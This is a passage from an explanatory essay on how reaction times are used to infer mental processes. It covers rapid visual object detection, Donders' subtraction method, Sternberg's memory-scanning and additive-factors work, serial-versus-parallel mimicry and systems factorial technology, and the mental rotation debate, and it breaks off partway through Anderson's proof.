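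They found the same with letters. Participants had to respond to a P but not to a B or an R. On some trials, a P appeared for 26 ms and then a B or an R replaced it for 26 ms. The first reliable responses came at 290 ms. For about the next 25 ms, participants responded on these trials as often as they did to an ordinary P, even though they consciously saw only the second letter. Their responses fully matched what they saw only after 415 ms. One-way processing therefore seems to be enough to start a response, though VanRullen thinks awareness needs signals to return to earlier areas.

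### Eye movements and the earliest reliable response

Kirchner and Thorpe (2006), in *Ultra-rapid object detection with saccadic eye movements*, obtained a shorter limit from behaviour alone by measuring a faster response, the saccade. This is a quick jump of the eyes that the brain needs only about 20 to 25 ms to programme. Fifteen participants saw two photographs side by side for 20 ms and had to look towards the one with an animal. The animals included mammals, birds, fish, insects and reptiles, and the other photographs showed scenes such as forests, mountains and buildings. Participants chose the correct side on 90.1% of trials, with a median response time of 228 ms.

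The fastest correct response in such an experiment may be a guess, because people sometimes move their eyes before they have seen enough, and with two sides to choose from, half of these guesses are correct. Kirchner and Thorpe therefore sorted the responses into 10 ms bins and looked for the first bin in which correct responses reliably outnumbered errors. The following table uses invented numbers.

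| Bin (ms) | Correct | Errors | Correct − errors | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 110 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 34 | 16 | 18 | 6.48 |
| 130 | 52 | 18 | 34 | 16.51 |
| 140 | 75 | 15 | 60 | 40.00 |

The last column gives the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

χ² = (correct − errors)² / (correct + errors)

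If everyone were guessing, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The 120 ms bin is the first to exceed this threshold, with 18² / 50 = 6.48. Some of its correct responses are lucky guesses. If half of all guesses are correct, the 16 errors imply about 16 lucky guesses, leaving about 18 correct responses that were guided by the photographs.

Testing many bins will occasionally produce a false positive, so Kirchner and Thorpe also required at least ten subsequent bins to pass. If a participant made no errors in the relevant bins, the first of those bins had to contain at least five correct responses. Across all participants, the earliest reliable responses fell in the 120 ms bin, which covers 115 to 124 ms. Individual minimums ranged from 120 to 230 ms, and accuracy at those minimums averaged 85.9%. Slower participants tended to be more accurate. Kirchner and Thorpe think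 participants differed in how they decided and moved rather than in how fast they could see.

If programming the eye movement takes 20 to 25 ms, then within about 95 to 100 ms the visual system had extracted enough information to locate the animal. In a separate test, eight participants only had to look towards a single picture that appeared on the left or the right. Their minimum reaction time was about 90 ms. Having to find the animal added an average of 47.5 ms to reaction times.

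If the brain can detect an animal within 100 ms, a window for "dog" that opens at 150 ms may open too late. In the example where the word is spoken at 600 ms, opening the window at 100 ms would lengthen it from 350 ms to 400 ms.

Even 100 ms may overestimate the processing time. A response time gives only an upper limit, and the first bin to pass the test depends partly on the number of trials. With ten times as many trials and the same proportions, the 110 ms bin in the table would have 180 correct responses and 140 errors. Its χ² would be 5.0, and the minimum would fall to 110 ms. Kirchner and Thorpe acknowledge that more trials might give a shorter minimum, but they think their result is close to the limit set by how fast nerves conduct signals.

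Detecting an animal and recognising a dog are also different tasks, and detecting the animal need not come first. Johnson and Olshausen (2003), in *Timecourse of neural signatures of object recognition*, asked people to check pictures against everyday categories, such as cat or chair, and broader ones, such as furniture. People took 56 ms longer on average to check the same images against the broader categories, although "animal" was easier than the other broad categories.

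### Simple differences between the photographs

Johnson and Olshausen also questioned whether the scalp difference at 150 ms is related to recognising animals. Landscapes often contain a horizon, so they have more contrast in one orientation than animal pictures, which may contain more fur-like textures. Early visual areas could respond differently to such features before the brain had identified an animal. This is a serious possibility because computer programs can use simple measurements of this kind to sort natural images into categories with 80 to 90% accuracy.

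The first experiment repeated the original design, with "animal" as the target throughout, and showed a difference between targets and non-targets at 137 ms. In further experiments, a word such as "dog" appeared before each picture, and participants judged whether the picture matched it. Every picture was a target for some participants and a non-target for others, so both sets contained the same pictures across the group. The early difference then disappeared, and in the main versions the averages first diverged between 171 and 207 ms.

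VanRullen describes a similar control from a 2001 study he did with Thorpe. Sixteen participants looked for animals in some blocks of trials and for vehicles in others. The researchers compared the response to animal photographs when animals were the target with the response to them when vehicles were the target, and did the same for vehicle photographs. In both cases the difference was close to zero until about 150 ms and then grew.

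This control shows that differences between the photographs cannot fully explain the signal at 150 ms, because features such as a horizon stay the same whatever the participant is looking for. To produce a signal that depends on whether a photograph is a target, the brain must have combined information from the photograph with the instruction.

The early signal does not show what information the brain took from the photograph. Someone who spends a whole block looking for animals might prepare to detect eyes, fur or certain textures, and detecting one of these could produce the signal before any brain state represented an animal. Johnson and Olshausen raise this possibility for the early signal in their own first experiment. When the target changed on every trial, participants had less chance to prepare, which may be why most of the differences came after 170 ms. The times still overlap, since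 the difference began at 152 ms in a version where participants responded only to targets.

The same objection applies to the fast eye movements. Kirchner and Thorpe measured simple properties of 20 animal photographs and 20 others, including contrast and variation in brightness, and found several differences. They then removed half of each set so that the remaining photographs did not differ on any measure. The median response time was still about 230 ms and accuracy about 90%. But these figures mostly reflect slower responses, so they are weaker evidence about the eye movements between 120 and 150 ms. Kirchner and Thorpe also accept that they did not test every simple property.

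Experiments with faces give more reason for caution. In *Fast saccades towards faces*, Crouzet, Kirchner and Thorpe (2010) found that participants reliably moved their eyes towards faces at 100 to 110 ms, but could not fully control these movements when the instructions changed. VanRullen (2011) describes an experiment with meaningless images that kept the overall mix of orientations and scales found in photographs of faces, and says it showed that people's tendency to look towards faces came from these simple properties. The fastest eye movements towards animals may likewise depend on something much less specific than a representation of an animal.

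### Decodable information and information the brain uses

According to VanRullen's 2011 article, brain signals recorded during the same kind of task can distinguish categories of photograph at 70 to 100 ms, but differ between targets and non-targets only from about 150 ms. The earlier time shows when the category can be decoded from brain signals, but not when the brain uses it.

Suppose a program uses a recording of brain activity at 80 ms to label photographs as animal or landscape, and is right 85% of the time. It may have done this by detecting horizons. The brain uses this information only if the activity carrying it influences something later, such as the decision to move the hand. The person might rely on different activity and be right 95% of the time.

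Scalp recordings can also miss information that the brain is already using. Kirchner and Thorpe's participants could start looking towards the animal at 120 ms, before the scalp difference appeared at 150 ms. Kirchner and Thorpe suggest that the 150 ms signal comes from a later process of selection, and that earlier signals, which researchers had dismissed as too early, deserve another look. Simple image differences can guide behaviour, so the brain may use an early signal even if that signal reflects texture or contrast.

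One way to look for evidence that the brain uses a signal is to check whether the signal varies with behaviour from trial to trial. Johnson and Olshausen separated trials with response times of 300 to 400 ms from those with response times of 400 to 500 ms. When the target changed on every trial, the difference between targets and non-targets began at 187 ms on the fast trials and 219 ms on the slow ones, or 195 and 258 ms with a stricter statistical test. When the target was always "animal", the early difference began at 137 ms on the fast trials and 148 ms on the slow ones, or 152 ms on both with the stricter test. They concluded that the later signal reflects recognition, which begins at a variable time between 150 and 300 ms, and that the early signal reflects simple features.

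Johnson and Olshausen also checked whether the later signal came from preparing to move the hand, by asking people to respond only to targets and then only to non-targets. The signal did not reverse when the instructions changed. It could still reflect the decision that followed recognition, so they treat its timing as an upper limit on when recognition occurred.

The brain may still use a signal whose timing does not vary with response time. Kirchner and Thorpe cite DiCarlo and Maunsell's recordings from monkeys, in which the timing of activity in visual cells varied little with response time, while the timing in movement-related cells varied closely with it. If most of the variation arises in preparing the movement, a visual signal could arrive at the same time on every trial and still guide the response.

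Leaving out errors can also mislead. Johnson and Olshausen sorted only correct trials by response time, a common practice that VanRullen's 2011 article criticises. VanRullen simulated people who sometimes guess, and whose guesses depend on brain activity before the picture appears. Removing the errors produced a difference between two categories before the picture appeared, although the simulated brain responded to neither. Johnson and Olshausen's participants made few errors, which limits the possible bias. Smoothing the recordings can cause a similar mistake. In another simulation, a standard filter made a process that started between 150 and 180 ms appear to start at 100 ms.

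Images that are hard to recognise help to separate the picture itself from what a person recognises in it. *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior* (2019) used Mooney images, black-and-white pictures in which the object is hard to make out. Brain activity reflected the image itself before 300 ms, but reflected what people recognised only after 500 ms. *Spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object recognition under uncertainty in humans* (2023) reports recognition-related activity as early as 110 ms, in visual, frontal and parietal areas at once. This activity peaked at about 150 ms, weakened, and returned from about 190 ms. When recognition can be decoded therefore varies greatly with the images and the analysis.

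Disrupting brain activity is a stronger test of whether the brain uses it. If a magnetic pulse at a certain moment makes people worse at finding a target, the activity it disturbed was probably helping them. Kirchner and Thorpe describe experiments by O'Shea and others that applied such pulses over the frontal eye fields, which help select where the eyes will move. The results indicated that these areas can help distinguish a target from other items as early as 40 to 80 ms after a display appears, even when people are not preparing an eye movement. But the participants were searching displays for a target, not looking for animals in photographs, and the frontal eye fields may have contributed only the target's location. The experiments therefore show that the brain uses visual information early, but not when it uses the information that an animal is present.

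## Searching a memorised list and the steps behind a reaction time

The limits on when someone recognised a dog or chose a word don't show what happened in between. Psychologists also use response times to work out which steps a person goes through, and whether one step ends before the next begins. Their methods go back to the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders, who began timing mental processes in the 1860s. Until then, according to Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders*, many scientists assumed that the mental operations behind a response took no time.

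### Donders' subtraction method

In *The speed of mental processes* (1868), Donders compared two tasks that he thought differed by a single mental process, and subtracted one response time from the other. First Sounds' *Ki! Ki!* describes one of the experiments, in which one person shouted a syllable such as "ki" into a recording funnel and another repeated it as quickly as possible. The second person sometimes knew the syllable in advance and sometimes had to recognise it first. A tuning fork traced a wavy line beside the recording, so Donders could measure the delay between the two voices by counting vibrations.

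Suppose people took 200 ms to repeat a syllable they expected and 280 ms to repeat one they did not. Donders would conclude that recognising the syllable and choosing the reply took 80 ms:

duration of the added process = time with the process − time without it

In early experiments described in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, people took 67 ms longer to respond to something they felt when the response depended on which side they felt it, and 154 ms longer to respond to a light when the response depended on whether it was red or white. The slides describe these experiments as flawed and too small by modern standards.

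The subtraction works only if adding a process leaves all the others unchanged. Someone who knows that "ki" is coming can raise the back of the tongue for the *k* beforehand, but someone who doesn't know must do this after hearing the syllable, so part of the 80 ms would be spent on articulation. Indefrey and Levelt relied on a similar assumption when they took the time of a button press from one task and applied it to another. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990), the psychologist James Townsend still considers subtraction useful, despite its strong assumptions.

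### Additive factors

In *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), the American psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed a method in which the experimenter changes how long a stage takes, rather than adding or removing one. They vary two features of the task, called factors, and measure the mean response time for every combination.

For example, participants might do the Stroop task, in which they name the colour in which a colour word such as "red" appears. The colour can be strong or pale, and the word can match or conflict with it. The times in this table are invented.

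| | Word matches the colour | Word names another colour |
|---|---|---|
| Strong colour | 500 ms | 600 ms |
| Pale colour | 560 ms | 660 ms |

The pale colour adds 60 ms in both columns and the conflicting word adds 100 ms in both rows, so together they add 160 ms. Two successive stages would produce this pattern if paleness lengthened only the stage that identifies the colour, and conflict lengthened only a later stage. If the bottom right figure were 720 ms, the factors would interact, and a researcher using Sternberg's method would conclude that they affect the same stage.

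Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, discusses a real experiment of this kind with 20 participants. Both factors substantially affected the mean reaction time, and their effects were additive. He describes this as consistent with two successive stages, one of which distinguishes the colours.

*Parsing a Cognitive Task* applies the method to three factors in a number task: the numerical distance, whether the numbers appeared as digits or words, and the complexity of the response. None of the interactions was significant, which fits three successive stages. A complex response added 249 ms to the mean reaction time but had almost no effect on the standard deviation, whereas numerical distance changed the mean by only 41 ms but the standard deviation by 19 ms. This may be because the time taken to compare the numbers varies more from trial to trial than the time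 taken to make the response.

The additive factors method has limitations too. An additive result is a failure to find an interaction, and a small experiment can easily miss one. Townsend notes that critics have questioned the statistical power of some studies that reported additivity. The method also assumes that each stage starts only when the previous one has finished. *Small is beautiful* explains that cascade models drop this assumption and allow more kinds of interaction. An interaction therefore need not mean that two factors affect the same stage.

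### Sternberg's memory-scanning experiment

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, measured how long people take to search a memorised list, three years before he published the additive-factors method. On each trial of his first experiment, participants saw one to six different digits, one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. A warning signal followed two seconds later, and then a test digit. Participants pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it had not, then tried to recall the list in order. The eight people whose results he analysed pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so they nearly always had the whole list in memory.

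The mean response time rose in an almost straight line:

response time ≈ 397 ms + 38 ms × number of digits

The slope was 37.9 ms per digit, with a standard error of 3.8 ms. The fitted line gives about 435 ms for a list of one digit and 625 ms for six, and it accounts for 99.4% of the variation in the mean times.

In a second experiment, participants kept the same list for many trials. The slope was 38.3 ms, although they had already used each list on an average of 120 trials. Practice with a particular list apparently did not speed up the search.

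Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the stored digits one at a time. On this view, the slope is the average time for one comparison, and the 397 ms covers everything that does not depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand. At 38 ms each, a person makes about 26 comparisons per second, about four times the fastest rate at which people can say digits silently to themselves. The silent rehearsal that participants reported is therefore probably not the search itself. Sternberg also reports that response times did not change when people had to remember extra items that had no bearing on the response, so the increase with list length seems to come from using the list rather than from holding more in memory.

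A person could stop searching as soon as they found a match. If the test digit is in a list of *s* digits and is equally likely to be in any position, they would then make this many comparisons on average:

(1 + 2 + … + *s*) / *s* = (*s* + 1) / 2

For six digits, this is 3.5 comparisons instead of 6. Each extra digit would add half a comparison to "yes" responses and a full comparison to "no" responses, so the slopes would be about 19 ms and 38 ms. Sternberg found almost equal slopes, which differed by 3.1 ms (standard error 3.2 ms) for lists of two to six digits. The difference rose to 9.6 ms when he included one-digit lists, because people said "yes" 50 ms faster than "no" to those. In the second experiment the slopes differed by only 1.6 ms.

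Sternberg inferred from the equal slopes that the search is exhaustive, meaning it continues to the end of the list even after a match. He points out that this could be faster than stopping at a match if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the search. If each check took 100 ms, six comparisons followed by one check would take 6 × 38 + 100 = 328 ms. Checking after every comparison and stopping at a match would take an average of 3.5 × (38 + 100) = 483 ms.

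Other researchers have found similar slopes. Corbin and Marquer, in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, cite a range of 35 to 45 ms per item from Sternberg's 1975 review. *The Sternberg Paradigm*, a 2021 replication, found an average of 50.7 ms. Its participants responded 173 ms faster when they saw the items than when they heard them, but each additional item added about the same time either way. This fits Sternberg's view that taking in the test item and searching the list contribute separately to reaction time.

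Sternberg also considered whether people compare the test digit with all the stored digits at once. If all the comparisons began and ended together, longer lists would take no more time to search. If their durations varied independently, people could respond only after the slowest one finished, and the slowest of six comparisons would usually take longer than the slowest of three.

The simplest case uses exponential durations, in which a process has the same chance of ending in the next millisecond however long it has already lasted. If each comparison takes 38 ms on average, the mean time to finish *n* of them at once is

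38 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)

This gives 38 ms for one digit, 70 ms for three and 93 ms for six. One-at-a-time comparisons would take 38, 114 and 228 ms. Using an upper bound that does not assume exponential durations, Sternberg found that the increase he had measured was too steep for any parallel process with independent comparison times.

### A parallel search with the same response times

Sternberg's bound assumes that a comparison runs at the same speed however many others are running. The comparisons might instead share a limited capacity, so that each slows down as the list gets longer. Several psychologists soon noticed that reaction time could still rise linearly with list length in such a system, and Townsend showed in the early 1970s that serial and parallel models could each mimic the other's increase. If comparison times are exponentially distributed, the derivation takes only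 a few steps.

In the serial search, comparisons run one after another, each at rate *v*. The chance that a comparison is still running *t* ms after it starts is e^(−*vt*), and its average duration is 1/*v*. The total time for *n* items is the sum of *n* independent exponential times, each with rate *v*.

In the parallel search, all the comparisons start together and share the capacity *v* equally. When *k* items remain, each runs at rate *v*/*k*. The chance that a particular one is still running after another *t* ms is e^(−*vt*/*k*). The chance that all *k* are still running is this number multiplied by itself *k* times:

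(e^(−*vt*/*k*))^*k* = e^(−*vt*)

The next completion therefore occurs at rate *v*. The system then divides its whole capacity among the remaining *k* − 1 items. Because the durations are exponential, the time already spent on an unfinished comparison does not affect how much longer it will take, so the next completion also occurs at rate *v*. This repeats until the last item is finished, so the total time is the sum of *n* independent exponential times with rate *v*, as in the serial search.

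For three digits at 38 ms each, *v* is 1/38 per ms.

| Unfinished items | Serial: rate of the one running | Parallel: rate of each item | Average wait for the next completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/38 | 1/114 | 38 ms |
| 2 | 1/38 | 1/76 | 38 ms |
| 1 | 1/38 | 1/38 | 38 ms |

Both searches take 114 ms on average, and adding Sternberg's 397 ms gives a mean response time of 511 ms. Their whole distributions are also identical. The standard deviation of the search time is about 66 ms, and the search is still unfinished after 200 ms on about 10% of trials. The experimenter therefore cannot tell the two searches apart by collecting more trials or by looking at the shape of the distribution.

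The two systems still differ internally. Before the first comparison ends, the serial system has not started on two of the three digits, while the parallel system is already working on all of them. So 38 ms per digit may be the duration of a single comparison, or it may be the delay added when a parallel system splits its fixed capacity across one more comparison.

The equal slopes are evidence about when the search stops, but they do not settle whether it is serial or parallel either. If the parallel search stopped at a match, the matching digit would be equally likely to finish in any position. The search would then end after an average of (*n* + 1)/2 completions, just as in a serial search that stops at a match. *Capacity and architecture of emotional face-ensemble coding* (2025) similarly distinguishes between these two questions and a third, how much capacity the system has.

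Townsend describes several ways psychologists continued to defend the serial interpretation. Some said it was simpler, but he replies that simplicity is hard to measure and that the parallel account can be the simpler one. When practice makes the line nearly flat, for example, a parallel system only has to gain capacity, while a serial system would have to become a different kind of system. He also warns that researchers who call a search serial for convenience soon come to treat it as fact. A flat line, however, can be strong evidence for parallel processing, because a serial system would have to speed up each comparison in exact proportion to the length of the list.

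### Factorial designs and whole distributions

In the title of his paper, Townsend compares serial and parallel processing to Tweedledum and Tweedledee, but says researchers can and should distinguish them. To tell them apart, he and others extended Sternberg's factorial method to parallel systems. Fific (2014) explains the resulting approach, systems factorial technology, in *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*.

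In the simplest version, participants memorise two items and then see a test item that matches neither, so they must complete both comparisons to be sure the answer is "no". The experimenter makes each stored item either similar or dissimilar to the test item, which gives four combinations. People reject dissimilar items quickly and similar ones slowly. The next table shows the search times if a quick comparison always takes 40 ms and a slow one 80 ms. For the shared-capacity search, these are the times each comparison would take if it had the whole capacity.

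| First item, second item | Serial | Parallel, separate speeds | Parallel, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, quick | 80 ms | 40 ms | 80 ms |
| Quick, slow | 120 ms | 80 ms | 120 ms |
| Slow, quick | 120 ms | 80 ms | 120 ms |
| Slow, slow | 160 ms | 80 ms | 160 ms |
| Mean interaction contrast | 0 ms | −40 ms | 0 ms |

The mean interaction contrast (MIC) measures whether slowing the second item has the same effect when the first item is slow as when it is quick. With L for slow and H for quick,

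MIC = (RT_LL − RT_LH) − (RT_HL − RT_HH)

In the serial search, a slow second item adds 40 ms whether the first item is quick or slow, so the MIC is (160 − 120) − (120 − 80) = 0. In the parallel search with separate speeds, a slow second item adds 40 ms if the first is quick but nothing if the first is slow, because the response already has to wait 80 ms for the first item. The MIC is (80 − 80) − (80 − 40) = −40 ms.

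Townsend reports a proof that the MIC is negative for every parallel system in which independent processes must all finish. This holds even if having two items in memory slows each comparison, because every condition has two items. The design can therefore distinguish a serial search from many of the limited-capacity parallel systems that produce the same straight line.

The MIC cannot distinguish the shared-capacity search in the derivation above from a serial search. When one item is quick and the other slow, each runs at half speed until the quick one finishes at 80 ms. The slow one is then half done and completes the rest at full speed by 120 ms. Because the system always uses its full capacity, the total time is the sum of the two amounts of work, as it is in a serial search. A negative MIC can rule out a serial search, but an MIC of zero is consistent with both accounts. *Second-order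 facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* (2025) lists the avoidance of mimicry as a major benefit of the approach, but this holds only if finishing one comparison does not speed up another.

This condition is part of an assumption psychologists call selective influence, which requires each factor to affect only its own process. The shared-capacity search violates it because the slow item finishes at 120 ms beside a quick item but at 160 ms beside another slow one. Experimenters usually check the assumption by confirming that responses are fastest with two quick items, slowest with two slow ones, and in between for mixed pairs. *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* describes this check for whole distributions of response times. The shared-capacity search would pass this check even though it violates the assumption.

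Researchers can also compare the whole distribution of response times in each condition. Fific gives four response times from one person doing the same task: 455, 245, 300 and 801 ms. Their mean is about 450 ms, which doesn't show how much they vary. Medina, Wong and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in Modern Mental Chronometry*, note that response times typically have a long tail of slow responses.

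The distribution version of the test uses the survivor function *S*(*t*), the probability that the person has not yet responded at time *t*. *The perceptual processing of fused multi-spectral imagery* gives the survivor interaction contrast (SIC) as

SIC(*t*) = [*S*_LL(*t*) − *S*_LH(*t*)] − [*S*_HL(*t*) − *S*_HH(*t*)]

In the serial column of the table, only the search with two quick items has ended at 100 ms, so the SIC is (1 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −1. At 140 ms, only the search with two slow items is still running, so the SIC is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. The curve is negative for 40 ms and then positive for 40 ms, so the areas cancel and the MIC is zero. In the parallel search with separate speeds, the curve is −1 between 40 and 80 ms and zero otherwise. When durations vary, the steps become smooth curves, but the serial curve still goes from negative to positive and the parallel curve stays at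 or below zero.

The survivor interaction contrast (SIC), a curve over response times, can distinguish systems with the same mean interaction contrast (MIC). In a task where checking either item is enough, a serial search could stop after one, so the response time would depend only on that item and the SIC would be zero throughout. A serial search of both items also has an MIC of zero, but its SIC falls and then rises. *The Abelian group structure of full factorial designs* (2026) gives results for serial and parallel systems under both stopping rules, assuming that the processes are independent and the distributions are in the right order.

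The number of conditions doubles with each added process, so two comparisons need four conditions and six need 2⁶ = 64, which would take a great many trials. Researchers also need to analyse each person's data separately. If half the participants had an MIC of 0 and half had −40 ms, the group average of −20 ms would suggest that everyone searched in parallel. Similarly, Fific points out that averaging data from people who use long multiplication with data from people who count crossings of drawn lines would describe a method that nobody uses.

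When psychologists applied the factorial design to short-term memory, they found strong signs of serial processing in some results and of parallel processing in others, with marked differences between individuals. Sternberg's conclusion from group averages may therefore not apply to everyone. According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, however, he reviewed the evidence in 2016 and concluded that a serial exhaustive search was still the best explanation.

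### Searching displays of up to 320,000 locations

Distributions can also help to choose between detailed models with similar means. Suppose two kinds of search both look at random places and take 10 seconds on average. The first ends as soon as a look includes the target, while the second looks more often but ends only after five such looks. If the wait for each such look is exponentially distributed, about 10% of searches of the first kind will end within one second, compared with fewer than 1 in 5,000 of the second.

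*Distributional signatures of computation* (van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues, October 2026) uses this kind of difference to study visual search. In the experiment, 94 people searched for a small face, made of 7 × 7 black and white pixels, against a background of random black and white pixels. The displays ranged from 400 to nearly 320,000 locations, counting each pixel as one location. In a baseline task, the target was bright pink and easy to find at any display size. The researchers subtracted the baseline times to remove the time needed to draw the display and move the mouse. This is Donders' method, and it assumes that drawing the display and moving the mouse take equally long in both tasks.

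They compared people with three computer models. The random drift diffusion model samples one randomly chosen location at a time and receives a noisy signal that tends to be higher at the target. It keeps a running estimate of how likely each location is to contain the target, and stops when one estimate passes a threshold. The guided drift diffusion model works in the same way but always samples the location with the highest current estimate. The third model is a simple neural network that processes the image itself. It places a 90 × 90 pixel field of view at random and checks many positions within it at once. If it finds a match, it checks the same area again, and if the match recurs, it verifies the location. It keeps no record of which areas it has already checked.

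For all three models, mean search time rose roughly linearly with display size. The human data had the same trend, which the researchers show for one participant who completed 1,398 trials. They could not use the slopes to choose a model, because a step in a model has no fixed length in seconds.

To compare the shapes of the distributions, they divided each search time by the number of locations in the display and pooled the results across display sizes, which makes sense only if search time rises in proportion to display size. They then stretched or compressed each model's time scale to fit each participant and measured the largest gap between the model's cumulative distribution and the participant's. They left the participant with 1,398 trials out of this comparison; the others averaged 171.

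The neural network came closest to the human distributions, followed by the guided model and then the random one. A second analysis, based on how probable each model made the observed times, gave the same order. Like people, the network often found the target quickly but sometimes took very long. The random model's distribution was shifted towards longer times, and its shortest searches, unlike people's, became longer as the displays grew.

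The ranking covers only three models, and the network differs from the other two in several ways. It has no map of the whole display, it works from real pixels, and it checks many positions together. The comparison does not show which of these differences explains its better fit. The network also checks a match against the target's true location, which a person does not know. If it does resemble human search, the choice between serial and parallel was too simple for this task, since the network works in parallel within each view and moves from one view to the next in sequence.

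Van Valkenhoef and colleagues suggest applying the method to systems whose workings are hard to observe, including large AI systems. Researchers would first need a suitable measure of time, such as the number of reasoning tokens a model writes before it answers. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues concede that a distribution's profile does not uniquely identify the mechanism that produced it, because different mechanisms may have similar profiles, a limited number of trials may produce a misleading profile, and one system may combine several mechanisms. In the three-digit search, the serial and shared-capacity versions have exactly the same profile.

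## Comparing rotated figures and the form of a mental image

Response times also raise a question about the format in which a mind holds information. Someone who remembers a dog on a sofa might hold something like a picture, which keeps the spatial arrangement of the parts, or something like the sentence "the dog is on the sofa". In the 1970s, psychologists tried to find out which format people use when they imagine an object turning.

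### Eight people and 1,600 pairs of drawings

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults pairs of line drawings of unfamiliar objects. Each object was an arm of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. Participants pulled one lever if the two drawings showed the same shape and another if they did not. In half the 1,600 pairs, both drawings showed the same object, rotated by 0° to 180° in steps of 20°. In the other half, the second object was a rotated mirror image of the first, so participants could not spot the difference from a single feature, such as an extra bend.

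Participants made errors on only 3.2% of trials. When the shapes matched, their mean response times rose in a straight line, from about 1 second at 0° to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the person. The average slope implied a rate of roughly 60° per second:

response time ≈ 1 s + angle / (60° per second)

A pair 80° apart would therefore take about 2.3 seconds. Shepard and Metzler analysed each person's data separately for each of the two kinds of rotation, and all 16 sets had a strong linear trend with no significant curve.

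The first kind of rotation turned the drawing in the plane of the page. The second turned the object in depth, which changes the lengths and angles of the lines in the drawing. People took no longer with the second kind, which suggests that they were working with the three-dimensional object. If they had been comparing flat patterns of lines, the second kind should have taken longer.

All the participants said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could only do this up to a certain speed. Mirror-image pairs took 3.8 seconds on average, nearly a second longer than matching pairs. With mirror-image pairs, participants typically said they had lined up one end of each object and then found that the other ends did not match.

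Larger angles might also take longer because it is harder to decide how to turn the object. In some blocks of trials, participants knew the axis and direction of the rotation in advance. Their response times still rose linearly with the angle and were at most 20% shorter, so Shepard and Metzler tentatively suggested that the rotation itself takes up about 80% of a typical response time. This estimate may be too high, because participants still had to work out how far to turn the object.

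The natural inference was that people turn a picture-like representation through the intermediate orientations, as they would a real object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the findings suggested that analog representations are important in thinking, which posed a problem for the theory that the mind works like a digital computer. Kosslyn's *On the Ontological Status of Visual Mental Images* compares a mental image to the display on a cathode ray tube and argues that such images are distinct from propositions, which are sentence-like representations.

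### A probe timed to meet the image

A straight line does not show that anything passed through the intermediate angles, because people might find it harder to match parts of two objects when the angle between them is larger. Lynn Cooper and Shepard tested the intermediate positions more directly in 1973, using letters and digits. Participants imagined a character turning clockwise in time with spoken commands. A real character then appeared, and they judged whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. They were quick whenever its orientation matched the one their image should have reached, even if that was far from upright, and they took longer the further it was from that orientation.

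Cooper removed the commands in a later experiment. She first estimated how fast each participant rotated shapes, then asked them to imagine a shape turning in a blank circle and used their rate to choose when to show a probe. For example, someone who rotates at 60° per second should reach 90° after 1.5 seconds. They should then be able to judge a probe at 90° without further rotation, but need another second to rotate to one at 150°. Cooper found this pattern, including at orientations in which participants had not seen the shape before.

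This is stronger evidence than a slope in response times, because Cooper used one set of response times to predict where the image would be in another task. It supports the claim that some internal state passes through values that correspond to the intermediate orientations. However, the state could be a turning picture or just a changing record of the shape's angle.

### Knowledge of how real objects turn

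The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that the timing might come from what people know about the world rather than from the format of an image. People know that an object turning at a steady speed takes twice as long to turn 120° as 60°. He called this knowledge tacit because people can use it without being able to state it. Participants asked to imagine a rotation may take this as a request to reproduce what they would see, including how long it would last. Pylyshyn (2002) still defended a version of this view two decades later.

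The best-known tests used a related task, in which people memorised a map of an imaginary island and scanned from one place to another in their mental image. Kosslyn and his colleagues found that longer distances took longer to scan. When Pylyshyn instead asked people to imagine a light going out at one place and immediately coming on at another, distance made no difference to how long they took. Other researchers found that people who merely estimated how long the scans would take also gave longer times for longer distances.

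Kosslyn replied that people can replace one image with another instead of scanning across the first, so the result with the lights does not show that images lack spatial structure. His group had found no effect of distance when people did not have to use the image to answer. He and Pierre Jolicoeur also led some experimenters to expect a different pattern of scanning times, and participants still took longer for longer distances. This makes it less likely that participants were responding to what the experimenter wanted, but they could still have been using their own knowledge of movement.

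Tacit knowledge is a less convincing explanation of Shepard and Metzler's results. Their participants had to respond as quickly as possible, so anyone who could compare the objects without slowly rotating them had good reason to do so. In a 1985 study, Michel Denis and Maryvonne Carfantan described imagery experiments to students and asked them to predict the results. Few predicted that response times in mental rotation would increase with angle. Pylyshyn could answer that people often cannot report tacit knowledge, but this makes his explanation harder to test.

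Pylyshyn separately objected to the idea that people rotate a whole image rigidly. In a 1979 experiment, he asked participants whether a piece belonged to a rotated figure. The apparent rate of rotation was faster when the piece formed a natural part of the figure. If people had rotated the whole figure before looking for the piece, the rate should not have depended on the piece. They may instead have worked part by part, which would fit reports from Shepard and Metzler's participants that they lined up one end first.

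### A picture and a list with the same behaviour

*The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) argued that the dispute had a deeper problem. A format affects behaviour only through the processes that use it, so an experiment always tests both together. A theorist can make up for a change of format by changing the processes.

Kosslyn and James Pomerantz argued that a sentence-like description should be especially easy to turn by 180°, since "left" only has to become "right" and "above" become "below". A 45° turn would need more complicated changes, yet people take longer to turn an image by 180° than by 45°. Anderson replied that pictures do not explain this either. In Kosslyn's computer simulation, a single large turn would require no more computation than a small one. The programmers had chosen to make the picture turn in small steps, and someone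 modelling a description could make the same choice.

He then gave a general proof. Suppose the first theory has three operations: *E* encodes a stimulus *S* as an internal state, *T* transforms that state, and *D* turns the result into a response. The response is therefore

*R* = *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*)))

Now take a second format and a translation *f* that gives every state in the first format its own counterpart in the second. Because no two states share a counterpart, a reverse translation *f*⁻¹ can recover the original. The second theory's operations are:

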